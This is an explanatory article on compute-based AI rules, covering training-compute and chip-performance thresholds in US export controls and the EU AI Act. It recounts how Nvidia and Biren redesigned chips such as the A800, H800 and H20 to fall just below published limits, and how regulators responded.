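# Engineering around numerical thresholds in compute-based AI rules

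## What do compute-based AI rules count, and why does a cutoff invite redesign?

A compute-based AI rule is a law or regulation that applies only when a measure of computing exceeds a fixed threshold. The measure may be a chip's calculating speed, the number of calculations used to train a model, or a data centre's computing power. Crossing the threshold may require a company to get an export licence, or to notify a regulator, test its model and report incidents. The United States has used such thresholds in its chip export controls since October 2022, and the European Union's AI Act uses one to identify the most capable general-purpose models.

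Regulators like to measure training compute for practical reasons, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It also rises with spending, so universities and small companies mostly fall outside the rules. But Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with ability, and ability with risk, and none of the three correlations is perfect. They therefore want compute used only as a first filter, with closer tests used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

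### Amounts of work and speeds

One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares an amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, a chip's FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

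Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an older data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. It performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s.

Real training runs never reach full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that Nvidia's later H100 chip achieves 40% of its peak. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, or two weeks on 10,000 chips. At the $2 per chip-hour he assumed in 2024, that costs about $7 million, and 10^26 FLOP costs ten times as much. He adds another 50% for failed runs and bugs.

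An outsider seldom has a record of chip-hours, but there is a second way to the same figure. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes 4 more.

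Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over it. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic that grows with the length of a text, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N must be the number in use. It is still accurate enough for a developer to predict, months ahead, which side of a limit a planned run will fall on.

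There is no agreed standard for which computation to count. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a broad mass of text, and leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler favour this narrow count, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total in the data they had in 2024. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

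### How the chip rules score a processor

Export controls apply to hardware before it is used for training, so they have to be based on its speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these controls, replaced its 2022 chip parameters a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS answered complaints about complexity by pointing to a simpler calculation.

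The central measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of combined multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because datasheets conventionally count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several sizes, the one that gives the highest score counts, and the scores of all processing units on the chip are added together.

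Multiplying by bit length stops a maker from changing the score just by quoting a different number format. Chips commonly run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the product stays about the same. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800, the main limit. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above that limit. The H100's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, but as Clark points out, that figure relies on a shortcut for data full of zeros that generally does not help in training. The BIS definition also excludes the shortcut. Without it, the figure is 1,979 trillion, which gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800.

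Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable area, in square millimetres, of the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. TPP alone would miss a die split in half, because each half has half the TPP and a buyer can use the two together. Each half still has the same performance density as the whole. Officials added the density limit in 2023 to prevent workarounds of the earlier rule, Export Compliance Daily reported. The area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing processes, so adding older silicon to the package does not lower the figure. For a chip with a TPP of 2,000, the strictest tier applies if the area is below about 338 square millimetres, and a second tier applies from there up to 625.

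Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model is in use, because the chip has to read nearly all of a dense model's parameters from memory to produce one token. If a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes, a chip that moves 3,500 gigabytes a second can read it 50 times a second, so a single user gets at most 50 tokens a second, however high the TPP. Bandwidth is less limiting when the chip serves many users at once, since one read of the parameters serves them all. It is less limiting still in training, where each read serves thousands of tokens and arithmetic speed is more often the tighter constraint.

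Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters most for large training runs. Thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their corrections to its parameters, so slow links leave them idle. Slow links have much less effect on a model that fits on one chip or a few.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines two kinds of bandwidth. "Total DRAM bandwidth" covers traffic between the processor and its working memory, whether the memory sits inside or outside the processor's package. "Interconnect bandwidth" covers the two-way rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. Any memory traffic left out of interconnect bandwidth must be counted in total DRAM bandwidth. Applicants must disclose both figures,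 but only total DRAM bandwidth has a limit.

### The main limits

The table gives the main numbers as of early December 2026. In it, "China" is shorthand for a longer list of destinations that varies by row.

| Rule | Quantity | Number | Consequence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export controls, upper chip tier | TPP, or TPP with performance density | 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed for China | In force; country list changed November 2026 |
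| US export controls, lower chip tier | TPP with performance density | 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence needed for China | In force; country list changed November 2026 |
| US export controls, high-bandwidth memory | Memory bandwidth per square millimetre | Above 2 GB/s | Licence needed for China | In force |
| US licence review policy | TPP and total DRAM bandwidth | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review for China, in place of a presumption of denial, if the applicant meets further conditions | In force since January 2026 |
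| US remote-access rule | Combined TPP that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies headquartered in China | Above 12,000,000 | Licence needed to supply the chips, anywhere in the world | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
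| Executive Order 14110, models | Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Report to the US government | Revoked 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological-sequence models | Training compute | Above 10^23 FLOP | Report to the US government | Revoked 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Peak speed, with networking above 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 FLOP/s | Report to the US government | Revoked 2025 |

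Both chip tiers exclude chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The table omits US state laws because they combine training compute with a developer's revenue, so a single number would misdescribe them.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the order's limit the first living example of a compute threshold. The limit was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order's cluster limit applied to a single data centre, as Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. It was a limit on speed, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the limit for models. A cluster of about 50,000 H100s reaches 10^20 FLOP/s, and at 40% of peak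 it would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Another US attempt to regulate models directly failed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed export controls on the weights (learned parameters) of certain advanced models, as part of a worldwide scheme known as the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme. It formally withdrew most of the scheme, including the control on weights, in the same November 2026 rule that limited remote access, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

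The new limit of 12,000,000 corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. That is a small installation by the standards of frontier training, because at 40% of peak it would need more than six months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule differs from a limit on each chip in the unit it counts by, since a per-chip limit does not restrict how many chips a customer collects. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also tried counting by recipient, using a cumulative TPP of 26,900,000, about 1,700 H100s, in an exception for low processing performance. A rule that adds up related chips or sites in this way is called an aggregation rule, and whether a company gains by dividing its purchases or its buildings depends mostly on how that rule is written.

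### Why a cutoff changes what companies build

In economics, a notch is a point where a small rise in some quantity brings a large jump in cost. As an invented example, suppose the duties above 10^25 FLOP cost a developer €3 million per model. Suppose also that each 10^23 FLOP cut from a training run (one per cent of the limit) makes the model worse and reduces profit by €200,000.

A developer that had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can cut it to the limit, lose €1 million and avoid €3 million. It cuts. A developer that had planned 1.5 × 10^25 would lose €10 million by cutting, so it trains as planned and accepts the duties. The break-even plan is 1.15 × 10^25. Put generally, a firm trims from its planned size x to the limit T when

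V(x) − V(T) < B

where V is the value of the product at a given size and B is the burden avoided. If many firms face this choice, few models should appear between 1.00 and 1.15 × 10^25 and a surplus should appear at or just below the limit. That surplus is called bunching, and it is the usual statistical evidence that people are adjusting to a rule.

So far, the rule has been weakened little. The first developer actually trained a smaller model, and that model is no more capable than others the legislators chose not to regulate. The developer may have avoided some paperwork that a regulator would have liked to see, but the limit was never precise enough for a difference of five per cent to matter.

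The arithmetic changes if the developer can recover the lost ability by a method that the rule does not count. Suppose a cheap method of this kind restores nine-tenths of the lost profit. Each 10^23 FLOP removed then costs €20,000, and the break-even plan rises from 1.15 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This harms the rule, because models of a kind it was meant to catch now fall outside the limit while losing little or none of the capability of concern.

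Heim and Koessler doubt that this is easy with training compute. They argue that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a less capable model, whereas a developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker. The argument holds while the architecture and algorithm stay fixed, but a developer can change the algorithm. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, and a count that stops at pre-training leaves these improvements out.

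They treat better algorithms as natural progress, not as circumvention. That seems right as a description of motive, since every developer wants cheaper training with or without a law, but the motive doesn't change the effect on a fixed limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months. At that pace, a level of ability that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 nine months later, even if nobody had tried to avoid the limit. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold on grounds that include algorithmic improvements, as Harned points out.

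The same test applies to a chip whatever use a regulator is worried about, but how much performance the buyer loses by trimming TPP depends on that use. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 has less arithmetic speed, which makes it worse for training. It may still run finished models nearly as well, because trimming TPP need not reduce memory bandwidth, which neither of the two chip tiers counts.

### Compliance, design and evasion

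In ordinary compliance, a company either meets the duties that apply above a limit or has a product that falls below it for reasons unrelated to the law. In below-threshold design, the company changes the product, the training run or the corporate arrangement so that the true value is under the limit. In unlawful evasion, the true value is over the limit and the company conceals it or ships without the licence it needs. Below-threshold design is lawful unless a rule provides otherwise. Some legal systems have anti-avoidance rules that do so by disregarding arrangements made mainly to escape an obligation.

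Evasion differs from design and ordinary compliance in facts that an inspector can check. Design and ordinary compliance differ from each other only in motive, which is often hidden. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer may have run out of good text or money, or it may have stopped early to stay under the AI Act's threshold. The finished model would be the same in each case, and so would an honest declaration of its training compute.

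Regulators have some ways to reduce the uncertainty. The exception for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres depends on the chip's purpose, and brochures and sales records are evidence of that. Under the January 2026 policy, an applicant must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The tests can expose a false figure but can't show why a true one is low. The explanation at least puts the company's reasons on record.

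A chip manufacturer may not know the performance of a design it makes for someone else. For some manufacturers, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that an advanced logic chip was over the limit, but an estimate of fewer than 30 billion transistors could rebut that presumption. The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for rebutting it.

Regulators and companies can disagree about what counts as design and what counts as evasion. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the new data-centre limit as a way to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". A company that had rented out chips in a third country could reply that no rule at the time counted rented computing. Morrison Foerster considers the agency's statements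 about the legal status of those earlier arrangements significant but contestable. Data centres that already provided computing above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence to continue.

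## How did chip makers design to the 2022 and 2023 export limits?

The first US limits on AI chips applied only to chips that were fast in two ways at once. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by bit length, came to 4,800 or more
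- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, adding up both directions over all its inputs and outputs but leaving out traffic to working memory

BIS presumed that it would deny most applications, so for a chip maker the licence requirement came close to a ban.

Officials had deliberately kept the test narrow. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told companies that BIS wanted the controls to cover only the chips of greatest concern and to disrupt trade as little as possible. When asked which definition of AI the agency had used, she answered that the controls depended on a chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

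If a rule covers only chips that meet both of two thresholds, a maker can keep a chip outside the rule by falling short on either one. The maker can therefore reduce whichever measure matters less to its customers.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 on computing and moved data between chips at exactly 600 GB/s, so it met both conditions. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed to Reuters (via The Express Tribune) that it had a substitute for Chinese customers, the A800. A Chinese distributor listed the new chip's transfer rate as 400 GB/s. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, the other main specifications were the same or virtually unchanged. The A800's computing score was therefore about the same, still above 4,800, but it needed no licence because its transfer rate was below 600 GB/s.

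Nvidia's spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. If customers could have restored the old speed by changing a setting, the A800 would still have needed a licence.

HotHardware wondered why Nvidia had gone as low as 400 GB/s, and whether it was saving room for a 500 GB/s model the next year. Part of the reason may be that the connection to the host computer also counted toward the limit. The A100 has 12 links to other chips at 50 GB/s each, plus a host connection that carries up to 64 GB/s. Eleven links and the host connection total 614 GB/s, which is over the limit. Ten links and the host connection total 564 GB/s, which would have passed, so Nvidia did leave some margin.

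Nvidia could also have brought the A100 below the other threshold, 4,800, by cutting its computing speed by 4% and leaving its links intact. That would not have worked for the newer H100, which scores about 15,800 and would have had to lose some 70% of its speed, but slower links worked for both chips. In March 2023 Nvidia confirmed that it had modified the H100 for export as the H800, which Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Nvidia would not describe the changes, but a source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters reporters Nellis and Lee that the main one was a transfer rate about half that of the H100.

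An analyst at the research firm CCS Insight called the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* describes the H800 as only a minor downgrade from the H100. Both can be right, because the loss in performance depends on how long chips wait for data from each other.

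Suppose a chip spends 10% of each training step waiting for data from other chips. Cutting its link speed from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the wait 1.5 times as long, so a 100-second step takes 105 seconds. Halving the link speed instead, as on the H800, makes the step take 110 seconds. If the chip had been waiting 40% of the time, the same two changes would give 120 and 140 seconds. Engineers can also hide some of the wait by having chips calculate while data is in transit, and customers with slow links have a strong incentive to do this.

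A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned of chips outside the controls that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It did not name the uncontrolled chips, but the A800 and H800 fit the description.

Nvidia also moved quickly. It said the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, so the work began before the rule was published or, at the latest, around that time. Nvidia probably had advance notice. At Kendler's briefing, a questioner pointed out that BIS had sent letters to Nvidia and AMD several weeks earlier and that, according to the companies, the letters restricted the A100, the H100 and two AMD chips. Kendler declined to comment on the letters.

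### Biren and the problem of counting links

The 2022 rule also applied to foreign-made chips, including Chinese designs, if they exceeded the limits and the factory relied on certain US technology. This mattered to Biren, a Shanghai company founded in 2019, because it depended on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make its BR100 processor.

Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* gives the BR100's original figures. The chip performed 2,048 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 16,400. Biren's own links to other chips carried 512 GB/s, and a standard connection called CXL carried another 128 GB/s, for a total of 640 GB/s. The score and the total bandwidth were both over the limits.

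Biren cut the same measure as Nvidia, but by much less. According to SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, it reduced its own links from eight to seven. Removing one 64 GB/s link lowered the total to 576 GB/s, 4% below the limit. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022) gives the same before and after figures. The article relays a Financial Times story in which six people said Biren and Alibaba were both redesigning chips.

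| Chip | Computing score (limit 4,800) | Transfer rate in GB/s (limit 600) | Over both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| Nvidia A800 | About 4,992 | 400 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| Nvidia H800 | About 15,800 | About half the H100's | No |
| Biren BR100, original | About 16,400 | 640 | Yes |
| Biren BR100, revised | Not reported | 576 | No, on Biren's count |

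The transfer rates for the Nvidia chips cover only links to other Nvidia chips. For the BR100 they include the CXL connection.

The last row depends on how the transfer rate is calculated. A senior engineer at Biren told the Financial Times that there were several ways to do this, and he had a point. The BR100 has two dies in one package, which exchange data at 896 GB/s. If that traffic counts, removing external links can never bring the chip under 600 GB/s. The 2022 rule applied to "all inputs and outputs" of an integrated circuit and did not mention links inside a package. One commenter asked BIS to define the term. The definition BIS published in January 2026 excludes links between chips in the same package, as Biren would have wanted, but it came more than three years after the rule and for a different purpose.

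The rule also relied on chip makers' own claims, taking a chip's speed and transfer rate to be the highest values its maker stated in a manual or brochure. Jon Peddie Research observed that the BR100's computing figures assumed a clock rate of 1 gigahertz, which is easy to change, and called this a major flaw in the regulation. SemiAnalysis doubted that anyone could verify that the link was missing. If the customer could switch the link back on, the chip would have been over the limit under the "programmable" wording, but finding out would require someone to examine the chip.

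TSMC had to decide whether to accept Biren's figures, and accounts of its decision conflict. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to China's GPU Specialist, Biren*, citing Bloomberg, said that TSMC had stopped shipments on its lawyers' advice while it assessed the rules. Air Freight News reported that the two companies had reviewed the design and concluded that it fell outside the restrictions. Bloomberg also reported that TSMC would keep shipping, which SemiAnalysis called false. In November 2022 TechNode still described the partnership as suspended, with Biren hoping that TSMC would make the redesigned chip. These accounts all rely on unnamed sources, but they suggest that Biren was in a weaker position than Nvidia, which could judge its own chip and begin selling, while Biren had to convince a manufacturer that would share the legal risk.

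The question stopped mattering for Biren in October 2023, when BIS put the company on its Entity List, a list of organisations that outsiders may supply only with a licence. This restriction applied regardless of how many links Biren's chips had.

### Why the 2023 rule dropped the transfer rate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on 25 October 2023 that replaced the test. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the revised entry removes interconnect bandwidth and adds performance density. The rule is confusing on this point, because BIS told a commenter who wanted a definition of the transfer rate that it "retains this parameter", but the revised entry for advanced chips contains no transfer rate. One remains only in a much weaker category of control, at 150 GB/s.

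Without the second condition, a chip maker could no longer avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's links while keeping its full computing speed. The A800 still scored 4,992 and the H800 about 15,800, so both now needed a licence.

BIS also clarified the computing score and renamed it TPP. The 2022 rule calculated the score using the bit length of the longest number among an operation's inputs and outputs. Chips commonly multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits, so a strict reading could have produced four times the intended score. The 2023 rule uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

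Even with one condition dropped, a limit on TPP alone would have left a new workaround open. BIS said it added performance density to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller data-centre chips that together would be as powerful as restricted ones. If a maker divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 6 into three, each part still has a density of 6, so the rule covers it.

The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, so four chips of 1,200 each would be free of the rule. A customer could use them to do the work of one larger chip, but buying, powering and connecting four chips costs more and wastes some of their speed.

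The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips outside the upper tier that have a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The upper limits are just below the A100's figures. Its TPP of 4,992 is 4% above the TPP limit, and its die of 826 square millimetres gives it a density of 6.04, which is 2% above the limit of 5.92. The lower band was for chips that BIS considered less powerful but still usable by "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" to train large AI systems.

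For chips in the lower band, BIS created an exception to the licence requirement called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller with a written purchase order could notify BIS before the first shipment to China, and the agency then had 25 days to study the chip and decide whether to object. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year. The exception did not cover data-centre chips in the upper band.

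BIS was still interested in the links between chips. In the same document, it asked for ideas about chips that could, for example, work together at full speed in groups of up to 256 but exchange no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside the group. It suggested it might exempt such products because they would serve small and medium training jobs but be of little use for the largest ones.

### Three chips against three limits

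The new rule was to take effect on 17 November 2023. Eight days earlier, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. Patel, Nishball and Xie, who write for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, had thought the government had closed every loophole.

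The bands are easier to follow when one turns them round and asks how much TPP a data-centre chip may have for a given die area without falling into either band. Below 1,600 there is no density test. From 1,600 up to 2,400 the density must stay below 3.2, and from 2,400 up to 4,800 it must stay below 1.6. This gives a ceiling that rises in steps and slopes:

| Die area in square millimetres | TPP must stay below |
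| --- | --- |
| Up to 500 | 1,600 |
| 500 to 750 | 3.2 × area |
| 750 to 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 1.6 × area |

Above 3,000 square millimetres, the ceiling is 4,800. Chip-printing machines cannot make a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, so a larger chip needs several dies in one package.

Nvidia's three chips each have a different die size, and a different part of the ceiling limits each one. The calculations below use commonly quoted specifications and rounded die areas.

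The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. It uses the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9. The TPP ceiling for a die of that size is 2,400.

The L20 performs 239 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,912. Its die is 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is 3.14, just under the threshold of 3.2. A die of that size would reach the threshold at a TPP of about 1,949 (3.2 × 609).

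The L2 performs 193 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 1,544. Its die measures 295 square millimetres, so its density is 5.2, far above the 3.2 threshold. It stays outside the rule only because its TPP is below 1,600.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Limit that matters | Margin below it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 | 1.9% |
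| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

Nvidia made three chips for China that were within 4% of three different boundaries, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Patel and colleagues described the chips as straddling the line on both peak performance and density.

Calculating the density can also reveal a reporting error. Tom's Hardware says that the L20 and L2 both use the small AD104 die, which measures 295 square millimetres. With that die, the L20 would have a density of about 6.5 and fall in the upper band. The L20's figures fit the larger AD102 die instead.

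All three chips contain silicon that Nvidia also uses for faster products, with some circuitry switched off. The density formula divides TPP by the whole area of the die, including the idle parts. A smaller die containing only the H20's active arithmetic units would have cost less to make, but it would have been much denser. At the H20's TPP of 2,368, any die under 740 square millimetres exceeds the density limit of 3.2. Complying with the density rule therefore cost Nvidia money, because it had to put a very large die into a chip with about 15% of the H100's computing speed.

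Buyers also lost far more performance than they had the year before. Customers who trained models on the A800 or H800 had waited somewhat longer for data, but they now needed nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

### Why the H20 could beat the H100

But Patel and colleagues also found that one of the new chips, identified in their title as the H20, was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished language model). A chip with a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed can be faster at this because memory bandwidth, not arithmetic speed, usually limits how fast a chip generates a response for a single user.

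The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 3,350 GB/s for the H100. For a model that takes up 70 GB, this allows at most 57 tokens a second for one user on the H20 and 48 on the H100. The H20's limit is 19% higher, which is close to the reported figure. The H20 also has more memory, 96 GB compared with 80 GB, which leaves more room for the text of each conversation.

The 2022 rule expressly excluded traffic to working memory from the transfer rate, and the 2023 rule had no bandwidth measure. Nvidia could therefore give its export chip more memory bandwidth than the original H100. Under the 2023 rule, it could also restore the links between chips to the H100's full 900 GB/s.

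The H20 loses its advantage when serving many users at once. Each read of the parameters serves all users, so the arithmetic per read grows with the number of users. For the same 70-gigabyte model at 8 bits, the H20 reaches its top arithmetic speed at about 37 users, producing roughly 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 users and reaches its own top arithmetic speed at about 295, where it produces nearly seven times as many tokens a second.

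This is a simplification that leaves out each user's own conversation, which the chip must also read from memory. Long conversations favour the H20 for this reason. Processing a long prompt before starting to answer favours the H100, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens each time it reads the parameters. The 20% figure therefore applies only to some kinds of inference, including a chatbot that has to answer each user quickly.

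BIS wrote its 2023 rule mainly to restrict AI training. It said the new bands were necessary to cover chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and by that standard the rule largely worked on the H20. The rule worked badly as a limit on running models, although the same document also mentioned China's use of advanced chips to deploy AI models.

### Gaming cards and the words "designed or marketed"

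Graphics chips for games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, and the lower limits of 2023 would have covered many of them. BIS therefore exempted chips below a TPP of 4,800 that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS said it wanted to keep the new limits from covering more consumer products as they became faster. Gaming chips at 4,800 or above remained controlled, but exporters could use the notification exception, which has a 25-day wait.

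Nvidia's RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, was one of those. It performs about 661 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 5,285. In early December 2023, HotHardware's *US Issues Apparent Warning To NVIDIA Over Redesigned Chip Shipments To China* mentioned rumours of a special edition for China. Nvidia released the card at the end of that month as the RTX 4090D. It has 14,592 processing cores, 11% fewer than the 4090's 16,384, which brings its TPP to about 4,708, 1.9% below the limit.

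Density does not affect that result. The RTX 4090D has a density of about 7.7, well above 5.92, and a data-centre chip with the same numbers would be in the upper band. The L20 uses the same type of die, which may have a TPP of up to about 1,949 in a data-centre product but nearly 4,800 in a gaming card, almost two and a half times as much.

The words "designed or marketed" are very important because they do not depend on what a customer later does with the chip. A company in China could buy gaming cards and install them in a server room. The cards would be worse for large training runs, because the RTX 4090D has only 24 gigabytes of memory and none of the fast links that Nvidia puts on the H20, but these drawbacks matter much less for small models and small jobs. BIS seems to have known that the wording was loose, since it asked the public how to define such chips more specifically.

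Treating gaming cards like any other chip would have meant requiring licences for a consumer product that shops sell individually, which would have burdened many harmless sales. The exemption avoids this but allows some leakage, and the ceiling of 4,800 limits each card's performance.

### "The very next day"

On 2 December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, told a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut line in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Fortune (2023) reported that she singled out Nvidia. She acknowledged that chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" about lost revenue and told them that national security mattered more.

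Nvidia answered that it was following "the government's clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products, according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. It had taken the same position on the A800 a year earlier. Its finance chief had said in November that about a quarter of data-centre revenue came from countries under the export controls.

Nvidia was right under the law as it stood. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published exact numbers and formulas, and Kendler had told companies that the chip's parameters decided the matter. BIS remarked in the 2023 rule that company compliance programmes are "designed to follow the rules as they are written". Raimondo did not really dispute this. Tom's Hardware's fuller account, *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'*, reports that she conceded that designing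 just below a limit was how export controls had traditionally worked.

Raimondo wanted to change that tradition. Government engineers would talk continuously with company engineers and tell them which capabilities the United States meant to deny China, and a chip that delivered those capabilities would be unwelcome whatever its score. This addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed, which is that a published formula covers only what officials thought to measure. But a firm that spends heavily on a chip for one market would have no number to rely on, only its understanding of what officials intended. The approach also needs officials who can argue with Nvidia's engineers on equal terms, and in the same speech Raimondo complained that Congress was underfunding the operation.

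Under the notification exception, BIS had 25 days to review a particular data-centre chip in the lower band and object. Nvidia kept the H20, L20 and L2 below that band, so they were subject to neither the review nor the licence requirement.

The US government imposed no new controls on the H20 for more than a year, and restricted its sale to China only in April 2025.

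## What happened when export limits turned to memory bandwidth and named products?

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 15 April. According to its filing, the requirement covers the H20 and any other chip that achieves the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government's stated reason was the risk that such chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its China chip, the MI308.

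In their filings, Nvidia warned that the change could lead to charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and later booked $4.5 billion, while AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million.

BIS imposed these requirements by letter, which can bind an individual company without a published regulation. It had also used such letters before the October 2022 rule. The wording that Nvidia disclosed contains no number. Read literally, it sets the memory limit at the H20's own bandwidth, about 4,000 GB/s, but press reports put the limit much lower. In May 2025 Reuters relayed an estimate of 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s from the investment bank Jefferies. By August Reuters was reporting a limit of 1,400 GB/s.

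The company that received the letter can still design a chip to fit an unpublished limit, while competitors, customers and researchers have to guess what the limit is.

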